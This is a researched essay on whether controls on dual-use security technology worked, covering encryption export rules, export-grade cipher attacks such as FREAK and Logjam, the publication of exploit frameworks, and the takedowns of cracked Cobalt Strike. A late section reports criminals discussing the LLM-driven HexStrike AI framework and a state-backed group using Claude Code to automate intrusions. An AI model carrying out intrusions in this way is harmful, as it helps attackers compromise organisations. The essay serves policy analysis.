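The strongest evidence that the controls failed is a count of foreign encryption products. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) listed 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 from 29 countries in December 1997. Britain made 139 of them and Germany 104. Japan's total had risen from 6 to 18. At least 167 products used ciphers stronger than DES, most often Triple DES, which applies DES three times.

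Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group, paid for part of the survey, and two of the five people who carried it out worked for Network Associates, which by then owned PGP. Their method was also generous, since they found products by posting requests on mailing lists and searching the web, and mostly recorded what sellers claimed. They judged that foreign products were on average about as good as American ones, but the survey did not test the products.

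A study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, finished in July 1995 and released in declassified form the following January, had already raised doubts about the quality of foreign encryption software. NSA staff examined 28 foreign programs and found that some were less secure than their makers advertised, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Releases Study on the International Market for Encryption Software* (1996). American software still dominated world markets and remained the usual choice where local firms offered no strong encryption. The NSA had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and the software industry had an interest in showing that they didn't.

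The two studies' findings are compatible. Hoffman and colleagues showed that a foreign buyer who looked for strong encryption could probably find it, while the government study showed that most buyers did not look and used whatever was built into American software. The government study also acknowledged that the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of ordinary programs, and that customers who could not judge a product's real strength sometimes chose a foreign one over an American one that only looked weaker.

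In 1998 the Cato Institute's *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products* called the controls "futile" because foreigners could make strong encryption themselves. Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, wrote that an earlier survey by Hoffman and colleagues showed that the controls had done nothing to reduce availability around the world. The earlier survey cannot show that, because it contains no estimate of how many products there would have been without the controls. Hoffman and colleagues suggested combining their figures with economic data to explain the growth in products.

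The controls may even have increased the supply of foreign encryption products. Brokat, a German company, barely existed in 1994. By 1998 it had 250 employees and half of the European market for internet banking software. A presidential advisory committee, whose report Hoffman and colleagues reprint, attributed the company's start to offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. American companies also made agreements with foreign suppliers, who added their own encryption to American programs.

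On the other side, the *2001 Foreign Policy Report* contains a finding by the Secretary of Commerce that the controls were achieving their purpose. This is weak evidence of delay, because the law required such a finding and the purpose was to restrict exports that would harm American interests, which a government can do even while foreigners buy the same products elsewhere. Officials did not have to consider foreign supply, because in 1996 Clinton had declared that encryption exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed, and had set aside the usual legal duty to take those products into account. The bureau's argument about the market is stronger. A small group of large companies supplied much of the world's encryption, so rules that bound them affected a great many users. The bureau admitted that its rules were harder to enforce on open-source software, which leaves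 no trail of sales.

### What people actually used

Web servers offer a better measure of delay, because anyone can connect to one and see which kinds of encryption it accepts. A browser and a server begin by agreeing on a cipher that both support. If either has only export-grade software, the connection is weak.

In an early round of the secure server survey it began in 1996, Netcraft reported that about one in three sites run by companies outside the United States could use 128-bit encryption. It concluded that the export rules had caused those companies little inconvenience, according to InternetNews' *Netcraft Survey Analyzes Use of Encrypted Transactions*. But about two in three sites could not use it, so the figure could equally support the opposite conclusion. In January 2000, the month the United States relaxed the rules, Netcraft found that more than 40% of sites outside the country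 offered only weak ciphers.

Eric Murray, a security consultant in California, surveyed 8,081 secure servers in mid-2000 and found that about a third were weak (31.5%, according to Livingston). This often-repeated figure includes servers with expired or self-signed certificates, which are faults unrelated to export rules. In the abstract of *Changes In Deployment Of Cryptography, And Possible Causes* (2001), Murray put the share that used only export-grade keys and ciphers at about 25%, which is the relevant figure for the controls. This is lower than Netcraft's figure, as expected, because his sample mixed American and foreign servers.

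Murray (2002), in *1024-bit RSA keys in danger of compromise*, reported that the share of servers with public keys of 512 bits or fewer had fallen from 25% to 17% by June 2001. According to Linux Today's *Weak Security Found in Many Web Servers*, he had told website owners that after January 2000 they had no legal or technical reason to support only 40-bit encryption. But the relaxation of export controls was not the only change that year. Murray also mentioned faster encryption hardware and the spread of a newer security protocol.

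Comparing countries helps to separate the effect of the rules from the general improvement. In March 2002, Netcraft measured the length of servers' public keys (Leyden, 2002). It sampled 137,000 servers and counted keys of less than 900 bits as short, according to eWeek's *SSL Keys Coming Up Short*. The table shows Netcraft's results alongside the rules that had applied in each country.

| Country | Sites with short keys, 2002 | Rules in the 1990s |
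|---|---|---|
| Canada | 13.5% | Mostly exempt from US export licences |
| United States | 15.1% | No limit on use at home |
| United Kingdom | 26.5% | US export controls applied |
| Spain | 31.9% | US export controls applied |
| France | 41.1% | US export controls applied, and French law restricted use |

Netcraft concluded that the American rules had slowed the use of strong encryption abroad. Much of the French figure must come from French law, so Canada is a better guide to what the American controls did. Canada was largely free of the controls, and two years after the rules changed, its share of short keys was about half Britain's. Canadian businesses may have resembled American ones in other ways, such as buying the same new software at the same time, which would exaggerate the effect. Comparing other countries with the United States understates the effect, because American companies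 often sold the weak version at home, so the American figure already includes some of the harm.

Five years after export controls were relaxed, servers that offered only weak encryption were rare. *When Private Keys are Public* (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009) reports that Lee, Malkin and Nahum (2007) tested more than 19,000 servers in 2005 and 2006, and that fewer than 5% were weak by Murray's definition. In a later, undated survey of the 20,000 top secure sites, Netcraft found fewer than 40, or 0.2%, that could use only weak ciphers.

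Online shopping and banking took off in the second half of the 1990s, when American customers could already get 128-bit browsers. For many ordinary users abroad, strong encryption became normal only in the early 2000s. As a rough estimate, the controls probably account for several years of that gap, though some websites would have been slow to upgrade anyway. In 2002, 15% of American servers still had short keys, although no law restricted them. Netcraft's explanation was that users could not see how strong a connection was, so nobody complained.

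### Export-grade encryption in 2015

The weak ciphers outlasted the rules by 15 years because software makers kept them so that new programs could still work with old ones. In the surveys of 2005 and 2006, over 90% of servers still accepted export-grade ciphers, even though nearly all could also use strong ones. Pettersen, a developer at the Norwegian browser company Opera, recalled that Opera wanted to disable 40-bit and 56-bit encryption in early 2005 but could not, because several important sites still depended on it. Opera disabled it in version 9, in 2006, and Mozilla's *Security in Firefox 2* lists the same change for Firefox.

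This should have made the leftover ciphers harmless, since a modern browser would never ask for one. But in March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. Someone who controls part of the network between a browser and a server can use it to trick both into using an export-grade public key. Bugs in most of the major browsers made the attack possible. On the day of the announcement, 36.7% of servers with certificates that browsers trusted still accepted such keys, according to Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015). The share then fell to 6.5%.

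Researchers described a related attack, Logjam, two months later. It exploits Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which two computers agree on a secret key by sending each other numbers calculated from a shared prime number. When the browser requests a normal exchange, the attacker changes the request to one for the export-grade version. The server replies with a 512-bit prime and signs its reply, but the signature does not cover which version the server is using, so the attacker can relabel the reply as a normal one and the browser accepts it. The attacker then has to work out the server's secret number before the browser times out.

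That last step should have been too slow, but programmers had copied the same primes from each other. Most of the calculation depends only on the prime, so an attacker can do it once in advance. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) needed a week for each prime, after which they could break any single connection that used it in about a minute. In March 2015, 8.4% of the 539,000 secure sites among the million most popular web domains, or about 45,000, accepted export-grade Diffie-Hellman. Of these vulnerable sites, 82% used a single prime that was written into many versions of the popular Apache server software.

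These flaws were quick to fix once people knew of them. In 2016 about 1% of servers still accepted export-grade Diffie-Hellman. David Adrian told Threatpost (2016) that criminals had probably not exploited any of the flaws, though governments might have used FREAK. He still considered them a lasting harm from the old rules, which had forced the designers of internet protocols to deliberately include weak options.

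### Who was delayed, and what did the intelligence agencies gain?

On this evidence, the controls delayed ordinary people's protection much more than they delayed determined users' access. With some effort, a dissident, a criminal or a programmer could get PGP in 1991, or a foreign product a little later. Someone buying a book from a French website in 1999 got whatever encryption the browser and server had agreed on, and usually didn't know what it was. The controls also burdened legitimate users in other ways. Peter Junger, an American law professor, went to court in 1996 because officials would not tell him clearly whether he could teach a simple encryption program to a class that included foreign students.

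An intelligence agency might accept all of that and still think the controls had worked. Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel from 1992 to 1994, told Jarvis and Martin that the agency knew criminals and terrorists would be able to write their own encryption. It was not very worried, because it believed small developers would make mistakes it could exploit. By his account, the NSA would happily have let them all go ahead if it could have been sure that no company with annual sales above $10 million would ever write an encryption program. The agency was mainly trying to keep strong encryption out of the products everyone used.

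Ordinary users' lack of encryption also helped the agencies find their targets. *It Came From Planet Clipper*, a legal article on key escrow, explains that an encrypted message used to stand out and suggest that its sender had something to hide. Once everybody encrypts, such messages are hard to pick out among millions of others, and it becomes much harder to learn anything from who is writing to whom. On this argument, the policy worked by delaying encryption for ordinary users like the French book buyer, and PGP's early escape did little to undermine it.

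How much the agencies learned as a result is mostly secret. Clinton's 1996 order stated that officials could not publicly discuss how foreign products affected the case for controls without revealing classified information. Documents leaked in 2013 by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, give some indirect evidence. One of them, written by NSA's British counterpart in 2010, describes a decade of aggressive NSA work to break the encryption in common use on the internet, which would have begun around the time the United States relaxed its controls. Jarvis and Martin think it possible that the agency, having lost the public argument, put more money into secret methods such as weakening commercial products. If so, the agency valued what it lost when the controls were relaxed. Adrian and colleagues add that the leaked descriptions of NSA attacks on virtual private networks are consistent with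 the agency having broken a widely used 1,024-bit prime, which would have been much harder if the internet's software had moved sooner to longer keys.

On the other side, Denning, who had supported key escrow, said that the FBI was not having much trouble with encryption in the 1990s. If she is right, the controls can have done little for the police, because there was little trouble to prevent. Any gains that the agencies could have made anyway, by bribing, hacking or persuading companies, were also not due to the controls.

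*Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, a 1996 National Research Council report, advised the government to relax the controls step by step, starting with permission to export DES, rather than abolish them. The committee, which had members from the intelligence world, expected encryption to become widespread in the long run and thought the benefits would outweigh the harm. But it also thought that if the government dropped all controls at once, most information technology exported from the United States might soon include encryption, and officials would lose much of their ability to influence it. The committee evidently believed that the controls were still slowing the spread of encryption in 1996, and the server surveys support that view. It is unclear whether the delay did more good than harm, because nobody has published a count of the messages that the NSA read thanks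 to 40-bit keys, or of the thefts from customers whom those keys failed to protect.

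## What happened after exploit frameworks were published?

American officials spent years trying to keep strong encryption inside the country, but the people who wrote programs for attacking computer networks often published them on purpose, and much of the opposition came from their own colleagues. At each release, critics predicted a wave of attacks, while the developers predicted that administrators and software makers would finally fix the flaws they knew about. Researchers have since tested parts of both predictions.

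### From SATAN to Metasploit

On 5 April 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN (Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks), a free program. According to a CERT Coordination Center advisory, it gathered information about the computers on a network by examining the services they offered to other machines. It displayed any weaknesses in a web browser. Administrators could use it to check their own networks, but intruders could also use it to look for weak points in other people's.

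The press expected SATAN's release to do serious harm. *Quotes about SATAN*, a list kept with the program's documentation, includes the Oakland Tribune's comparison to "randomly mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 addresses". Farmer argued that SATAN would improve security by forcing managers to fix known flaws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Author of Satan Computer Program Fired*. His employer, Silicon Graphics, dismissed him a few days before the release. A month later Sun Microsystems hired him to write programs that protect networks, according to the same newspaper's *Sun Hires Satan Software Designer* (1995).

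Two days after SATAN's release, Klaus (1995), in *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE*, told a mailing list for security specialists that it "looks like we survived". He doubted that many intruders would bother with a program that needed several other pieces of software and 32 megabytes of memory, a lot at the time. Ley (1995) replied that SATAN was never designed to exploit flaws on other people's systems. These were early opinions rather than measurements. SATAN also only reported weaknesses, so its quiet release is weak evidence about software that can exploit them.

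HD Moore, an American security researcher, released the exploit framework Metasploit for free in 2003. Testers hired by companies to try to break into their systems no longer had to write an exploit for every flaw, and the framework spared intruders the same work. Rapid7, a security company, bought the project in 2009 and still publishes a free version. Its developers add exploits as new flaws come to light. In 2019 Rapid7 announced one for BlueKeep, a serious Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed earlier that year. Rapid7's public hacking contest for the Metasploit community in January 2020 filled up before it opened.

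Researchers also use Metasploit to date exploits. Much published exploit code is only a proof of concept, which shows that a flaw is real but may need more work before it is useful to an attacker. In *Expected Exploitability* (2021), researchers estimated when a fully working exploit first existed for each flaw by looking up when one had appeared in Metasploit or in Canvas, a commercial rival. Even with several other sources, they could date only 10% of the exploits, and they warned that some proofs of concept are easy to turn into working exploits before those dates.

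### How many flaws get a public exploit?

Most software flaws never get public exploit code. In *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020) examined 75,807 flaws from the CVE list, the standard public catalogue, over six years. They found public exploit code for 3,164 of them, and estimated that about 4.1% of flaws get some within a year. When code did appear, the median delay was two days, although the mean was 91 days because some exploits came out very late. An administrator who waits for a public exploit before installing a patch may therefore get hardly any warning.

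The seventh volume of *Prioritization to Prediction* has data on whether a public exploit predicts attacks. The Cyentia Institute wrote it for Kenna Security, which sells software for deciding which flaws to fix first. The report gives the shares of flaws that had public exploit code, recorded attacks or both, and the last two columns of the table are calculated from those shares.

| Flaws published | Number | Had public exploit code | Attacked, among flaws with public code | Attacked, among the rest |
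|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2017 | 94,077 | 22.4% | about 5% | about 0.8% |
| 2017–2020 | 59,695 | 6.5% | about 20% | about 2.6% |

In both periods a flaw with public code was roughly seven or eight times as likely as any other to appear in records of attacks, so public code is a useful warning sign. But four out of five flaws with public code in the newer data had no recorded attack, and about a third of the flaws that attackers used had public code. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, found almost the same proportion in a different collection, where 36.4% of 3,758 flaws with evidence of attacks had a dated public exploit.

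The change between the two periods mostly reflects changes in record-keeping. The CVE list grew enormously from 2017, when many more organisations became able to add to it, and Kenna Security used more sources of attack data for the later years. The table therefore doesn't show that exploit code became four times as dangerous.

Defenders use the link between published exploit code and attacks to decide what to patch first. FIRST, an international association of security teams, runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates how likely attackers are to use a given flaw. The original version, described in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), covered the 12 months after a flaw was published. FIRST now updates the scores daily, and they cover the next 30 days. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), the inputs include the software's maker,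 the flaw's age, how often people mention it online and whether exploit code is public. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues reported in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) that their new version was 82% better than earlier ones at identifying the flaws attackers use. FIRST does not release the model or its data, so outsiders can't easily see how much a published exploit contributes to a particular score.

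### Did the code bring the attacks?

EPSS can predict attacks well even if published exploits cause none of them. A flaw that is easy to exploit, in software that many people run, attracts both the researchers who write Metasploit modules and the criminals who would have attacked anyway. Sometimes researchers write exploit code to understand attacks that have already begun. Databases can also record the publication of an exploit as an attack. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy discovered that one of their collection programs had done this, which accounted for 40% of the attack dates in their first measurement. Anyone who used those dates would have found a very close link between publication and attack.

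The studies that come closest to isolating a cause deal with the disclosure of flaws, with or without exploit code. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used 14 honeypots, which are computers that exist only to record attacks. They observed 328 randomly chosen flaws over nine weeks between November 2002 and December 2003. For each flaw that became public in that time, they compared the change in attacks with the change for flaws that were still secret, so that a general rise in hacking would not distort the result.

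Announcing a flaw without a patch raised attacks on a computer by about 0.74 a day. Attacks fell by about 0.48 a day when a patch followed, but rose by about 0.25 a day when the announcement and the patch came out together. The patch seems to have helped attackers by revealing what was wrong. The first attack came on average 16 days after publication when a patch came with the announcement, and 40 days after publication without one. These estimates are fragile because attackers used only 44 of the 328 flaws. A regression in the same paper also showed a small rise in attacks after a patch, while the simpler comparison showed a fall.

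A much larger study found that disclosure changed the timing of attacks more than their number. In an LSE blog article, *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?*, Ransbotham and Mitra (2016) described their analysis of 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. They compared flaws announced to everyone at once with flaws first reported privately. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws started sooner and spread faster, but they also stopped sooner, and the total number was about the same.

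In their 2015 paper, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Ransbotham and Mitra report that full disclosure let attacks reach a larger part of the target population. They infer that it also made defenders act sooner, reasoning that attackers give up on a flaw once it stops working. That is plausible, but they observed only the attackers' side. They also warn that even if the total number of attacks is similar, poorer and less sophisticated organisations may suffer more of the harm.

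The best evidence on exploit code itself comes from Kenna Security, which used records from nearly 500 organisations and attack data from Fortinet, a firewall maker. It compared flaws whose exploit code came out before the patch with flaws whose code came out afterwards. When the code came first, attacks came an average of 98 days earlier. Organisations did not fix those flaws any faster, taking 63 days on average compared with 53 when the patch came first.

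Cyentia's analysts considered whether exploit code released before a patch merely helped defenders notice attacks sooner. They rejected the idea because detection signatures also arrived later when the code came first. They then wrote that they had ruled out every other explanation, but that claim is too strong. Exploit code is especially likely to appear before a patch when intruders are already using the flaw, and attacks on such flaws would be early whatever researchers published. The slower repairs can also be explained by how they were timed, since repair time was measured from the flaw's announcement and nobody could install a patch that did not yet exist.

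Still, the result counts against the prediction of faster patching. If exploit code made organisations hurry, the effect should have appeared with flaws that had a working exploit and no patch, because those are emergencies.

Kenna Security also found that attacked flaws with public code drew nearly 15 times as much attack activity as other attacked flaws, across six times as many organisations. Some of that gap must come from the choice of flaws, because people write exploits for the software that matters most. Other evidence suggests that wider knowledge also brings in more attackers. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite research by Bilge and Dumitraş, who used data from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. These attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and afterwards their volume rose by up to 100,000 times.

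Honeypots recorded an attack on one flaw in Fortinet equipment within six days of the release of exploit code, according to Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC*.

### Who used the published tools?

Paul Litvak, a researcher at the Israeli security company Intezer, tried to find out which attackers relied on free public tools. His *Advanced Pasta Threat* (2020) describes a program that compiled dozens of published attack libraries in every way it could, then searched Intezer's collection of malicious software for the resulting code patterns. The program could therefore recognise a public library even inside an attacker's own software. Litvak checked 80 projects this way and added 29 script-based tools from other companies' reports, according to The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020).

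The users ranged from ransomware gangs to government agencies. Litvak sorted them by skill. Some groups copied code they barely understood and forgot to remove the author's text from it. Others, mostly professional criminals, understood the tools well enough to adapt them. The most capable, often working for states, built the tools into their own software.

States that can afford to build their own hacking tools still have a reason to use free ones, which make an attack harder to trace to them. Litvak found that Turla, a hacking group usually linked to Russia, had used Metasploit for the first stage of its intrusions for about two years. If an attack failed, investigators found only traces of a program that anyone could have downloaded. Criminals, by contrast, use public tools mainly to save money.

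Attackers adopted only some of the published tools. Programs for controlling an infected computer remotely were among the most popular. Attackers rarely used published tools for stealing passwords. Gridinsoft's *Hackers are increasingly using open source tools for attacks* reports Litvak's explanation that criminals could already get better ones on the black market. Publishing those tools therefore added little. Attackers also rarely adopted tools that required deep expertise, even when the benefits were obvious. Intezer suggested that people who publish attack tools should make their code deliberately complicated. This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's argument that publication matters most to people who can use a discovery but could not have made it.

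Litvak could only examine malware that someone had caught and attributed to a group, and groups that reuse familiar code may be easier to catch. His map shows that public tools spread widely among attackers, but we can't tell from it how many attacks would have failed without them.

Two other studies show what attackers do when researchers do not supply them with exploits. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) covers RuMarket, an online market where criminals sell exploits. Half of the exploits sold singly there went on sale within 75 days of the flaw's disclosure, and the sellers were getting faster. This paid supply was still slower than the two-day median that Householder and colleagues found for public code. *Software Updates Strategies* (2022) examined campaigns by advanced persistent threats, the security industry's term for well-organised groups that often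 work for governments. Most of these groups preferred flaws that were already public, though they could presumably have found others.

### What defenders gained

Security testers give three main reasons for publishing attack tools. The tools let a company test its defences against the methods real intruders use, they help people write rules for detecting attacks, and they put pressure on software makers to fix flaws. The evidence for each reason varies in quality.

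Better detection is the benefit of publication with the clearest support. Because Litvak had the source code of the public tools, he could write detection rules that recognised it inside other programs, even if an attacker changed a few words. In June 2020 Intezer used one of these rules to find many samples of software from Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, that hardly any antivirus product had recognised. Without publication, Lazarus would have had to write that part of its software itself, and Intezer would have had no public original to compare it with. This benefit depends on attackers using public code, so it offsets some of the harm of publication but does not show that publication is better overall.

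The evidence on whether published exploits made vendors release patches sooner is indirect. Arora, Telang and colleagues found in 2005 that software makers released patches earlier when a flaw was already public, but they measured the effect of announcing a flaw, which can be done without publishing an exploit. Customers also have to install the patch, and Kenna Security found no sign in its comparison that early exploit code made them do so faster. Their speed depended far more on who made the software. Organisations fixed half of the flaws in Google and Microsoft products in about 22 days, but took around 900 days to fix half of those in Linux and in products from the business software company SAP. Kenna attributed the difference partly to automatic updates.

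Testing is the most common use of Metasploit by legitimate users and the hardest to assess. When a tester finds a hole before an intruder does, the break-in that the company prevented leaves no record. Harmful uses do show up in attack logs, so studies based on those logs will tend to make publication look worse than it is. Litvak told The Daily Swig that he knew of no hard data on the benefits of public attack tools, and that he doubted the value of those that bundle everything an intruder needs.

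Researchers can also delay publishing an exploit and keep some of the benefit. Kenna Security recommended leaving time between the patch and the exploit, and praised Google's security researchers for giving users an extra 30 days to install a patch before publishing full details. Testers would still get the exploit, but a month later.

### GitHub removes an exploit

The most-discussed attempt to stop publication was GitHub's removal of an exploit for Exchange Server, Microsoft's email software for organisations. On 2 March 2021 Microsoft, which owns GitHub, released patches for four flaws in the software. Attackers were already using the flaws, and at least ten advanced groups had done so by the time Dark Reading reported on the case. On 10 March Nguyen Jang, an independent researcher, published a program on GitHub that combined two of the flaws. It was the first fully functional public exploit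 for them. GitHub took it down within hours, according to Vice's *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on GitHub*.

GitHub said it removed the code because it targeted a recently disclosed flaw that attackers were actively using, and GitHub's rules forbade active exploits. Jang said that publishing would prompt organisations to patch. In CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher’s Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate*, Katie Moussouris of the security firm Luta Security agreed that exploit code can be the push an organisation needs. Other analysts replied that small organisations often can't patch quickly, even when pushed. Matt Graeber, of Red Canary, thought researchers could study exploits and recommend defences without publishing the exploits.

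Some researchers also suspected a conflict of interest, saying that GitHub left up exploits for other companies' patched software but removed this one because it embarrassed its owner, Microsoft. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, disagreed and said that GitHub had removed code aimed at other companies' products before (Packet Storm, *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities*).

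GitHub's removal of the Exchange exploit did not stop anyone who was determined to get the code. Copies stayed available on other sites, including GitLab, according to Vumetric's *Microsoft's GitHub under fire after disappearing proof-of-concept exploit for critical Microsoft Exchange* (2021). The groups already breaking into Exchange servers had their own exploits. If the removal delayed anybody, it was less skilled attackers who looked only on GitHub, and only until they found another copy. Tenable's *GitHub’s Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* objected that the removal hampered defenders, who wanted to study the code and write detection rules, while the attacks carried on. But defenders could find the copies just as easily, so the removal probably did little to hamper them either.

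GitHub then rewrote its rules. It published a draft for comment in April 2021, and SecurityWeek reported that security researchers disliked it. In the final version, published in June, GitHub explicitly permitted dual-use security research, said it would assume good intentions, and added a right of appeal (*Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research*, 2021).

GitHub once treated an active exploit as forbidden material, but its current rules let it restrict a particular copy only in rare cases of very widespread abuse, to interrupt an attack that uses GitHub itself to deliver the code. It usually does this by making people log in first. Complete removal is a last resort, for instance when the code is in a "gist" like Jang's, a short snippet that GitHub can't put behind a login. The company also says it does not aim to clear a piece of dual-use code from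 the site permanently.

### Frameworks run by language models

By 2025 developers were publishing programs in which a language model chooses security tools, runs them and decides what to do next. One of them, HexStrike AI, connects a model to more than 150 existing tools. The security company Check Point reported in September 2025 that people on criminal forums were discussing how to use HexStrike AI against newly announced flaws in Citrix network equipment soon after the program was released. Some posters claimed success, but criminals exaggerate, so the posts are reliable evidence only of interest.

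Anthropic gave a more detailed account of actual use that November. It reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had built such a framework around Claude Code, its programming assistant, and aimed it at about 30 organisations. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source testing tools and wrote little malware, so the model's contribution was to run familiar tools faster and with fewer people. The model also made mistakes, such as reporting stolen passwords that did not work. Anthropic closed the group's accounts. No provider could have done this if the group had been running an open-weight model.

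Public records do not yet show exploits appearing for a much larger share of flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of the programme through which Anthropic gave selected organisations early use of Claude Mythos, includes a group of 84,790 flaws. By 28 October 2026, 4.75% of them had public exploit code, close to the 4.1% that Householder and colleagues had measured years earlier, and attackers had exploited 1,265 of them, or about 1.5%. An unchanged share can still mean many more exploits if researchers are reporting more flaws. The 4.75% figure also excludes exploits that people keep private, including any written by models, and many attacks use unpublished code.

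## Did licences and takedowns keep commercial attack tools from criminals?

Metasploit was free to anyone, but some companies that sell attack tools have tried to choose their customers. The clearest case is Cobalt Strike, a program for security testers. Its sellers vetted buyers and followed export rules, but criminals pirated it. From 2023, Microsoft and several police forces joined its owner in trying to force the pirated copies offline.

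### Choosing the customers

Once testers have broken into a client's network, they use Cobalt Strike to find out whether the client's staff would notice a skilled intruder. They install a small program called Beacon on one computer, and Beacon contacts a server that the testers control, known as a command-and-control server, for orders. Beacon can run commands, copy files, record keystrokes and scan for other machines to attack, according to *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response company, Mandiant. Testers can also disguise its traffic as ordinary web browsing. Fortra, the American company that owns Cobalt Strike, writes that the product "aspires to differ little" from the malware it imitates, which makes it just as useful to a criminal.

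Fortra says it screens every order and trial request for Cobalt Strike, checks foreign buyers against US government lists of banned parties, and asks whether each buyer has a plausible use for the product. The trial version is worse at evading defences than the licensed one. Licensed copies put a customer identifier, or watermark, into the files they generate. The US Commerce Department placed Cobalt Strike in the export category that covers encryption software, and Fortra reports all export sales to the government.

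Strategic Cyber LLC, the original developer of Cobalt Strike, described refusing a trial request that appeared to come from a detective in a small-town police department. The department was real, but the company could not see why it would need the product. A few days later, a strangely written reply came from the same address under the name "Minolta Copier". The company concluded that someone had hacked the department's printer, and it called the police to warn them.

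In August 2024 Bob Erdman of Fortra said that the company turned down about as many licence requests as it granted (The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, *Disrupting Cracked Cobalt Strike*, 2024). He did not say how many of the refused applicants were honest testers. Fortra also refused Microsoft, which had tried to buy a copy to study. MDSec, which sells a rival product called Nighthawk, relies largely on a high price and a minimum number of users to limit sales to established testing teams. This makes vetting easier, but it also shuts out small firms with legitimate work.

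### How criminals got it

Criminals got round the screening by altering older versions of Cobalt Strike to run without a valid licence and sharing these "cracked" copies on file-sharing sites, social media and criminal markets. MDSec considers trial copies that run on the customer's own computers one of the most likely sources of leaks, and does not offer them. SiliconANGLE (2022) reported that Cobalt Strike's source code had allegedly leaked in 2020.

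In November 2022, Google researchers counted 34 hacked release versions of Cobalt Strike, made up of 275 distinct program files, Security Affairs reported. The oldest dated from 2012 and the newest was version 4.7, the latest on sale, so vetting and technical protection had not kept the current version from criminals.

Britain's National Crime Agency says that pirated copies of Cobalt Strike had been the "go-to" intrusion tool since the mid-2010s. Legal versions come with free training guides and videos, so people with little skill or money could use the pirated ones. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the leak helped attackers who could follow instructions but could not have written such a program. It also helped some who could have written one. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) reports that groups acting for Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran used cracked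 copies.

Ransomware gangs, who encrypt a victim's files and demand payment, became the most notorious users. Microsoft linked cracked copies of Cobalt Strike to the attacks on Ireland's public health service in 2021 and on the Costa Rican government in 2022. It also linked the ransomware families that used the tool to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries, though that figure may include attacks in which nobody used Cobalt Strike. Mandiant's records are a better guide to how common the tool was. Its investigators found Cobalt Strike's Beacon in 28% of the intrusions they examined in 2021, and it was the malware they saw most often for five years in a row.

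### The court order and Operation Morpheus

Microsoft began its campaign in 2021, after one of its investigators, Jason Lyons, noticed that many otherwise separate ransomware attacks involved cracked Cobalt Strike. It started by removing cracked copies from its own cloud service. Fortra had been asking file-sharing sites to remove pirated copies, but had no good way to shut down the servers attackers were using. Fortra and Health-ISAC, an association of health organisations that share information about threats, joined Microsoft in early 2023.

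The three organisations obtained an order against the servers from a federal court in New York on 31 March 2023 and announced it on 6 April. They had argued mainly that the criminals were infringing copyright in Cobalt Strike and in Microsoft code. Richard Boscovich, a Microsoft lawyer, said on the podcast that they chose this argument because American law usually protects hosting companies from liability for what their customers do, but makes an exception for copyright. A host that ignores a valid copyright complaint risks large penalties. A court order also cuts short the usual exchange of letters between the copyright owner and the host.

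Fortra could identify pirated copies by their watermarks. It supplied a list of more than 200 illegitimate watermarks, traced to 3,500 servers, according to Microsoft's *Inside the fight against hackers who disrupted hospitals and jeopardized lives* (2023). Microsoft wrote programs that contacted suspicious servers, downloaded a copy of Beacon from each and checked its watermark against the list. If the copy was unlicensed, another program emailed the hosting company. Lyons said the programs sent a couple of thousand emails a day. This method let the companies leave licensed testers alone, which a general ban on such software could not have done.

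The order had legal force only in the United States. Axios' *Microsoft and cybersecurity firm Fortra go after top hacking tool* (2023) reported that it also covered servers criminals might set up there later, so the companies did not have to return to court each time. Elsewhere they had to persuade hosts to take servers down, and they wrote more than 30 versions of the notice to suit different countries' laws.

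By July 2023 Microsoft had seized 153 domains. It had detected nearly a thousand cracked servers a day at the start, and the daily count had since fallen by half in the United States but by only a quarter worldwide. Attackers were already moving their servers to China and Russia.

The National Crime Agency coordinated a second campaign, Operation Morpheus, with Europol and police from six other countries. In the last week of June 2024 they acted against 690 unlicensed servers at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week 593 of them, or 86%, were offline. Police took down some themselves and asked providers to deal with others.

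However, Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* for July to December 2024, the six months after the operation, reported a 12% increase in Cobalt Strike servers. Spamhaus, which tracks malicious servers, had supported the takedown, so it had no obvious reason to play down the operation's results.

### What fell by 80%?

In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80% in two years. Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* does not give the underlying counts or the method, and the company has an interest in showing that criminals no longer rely on its product.

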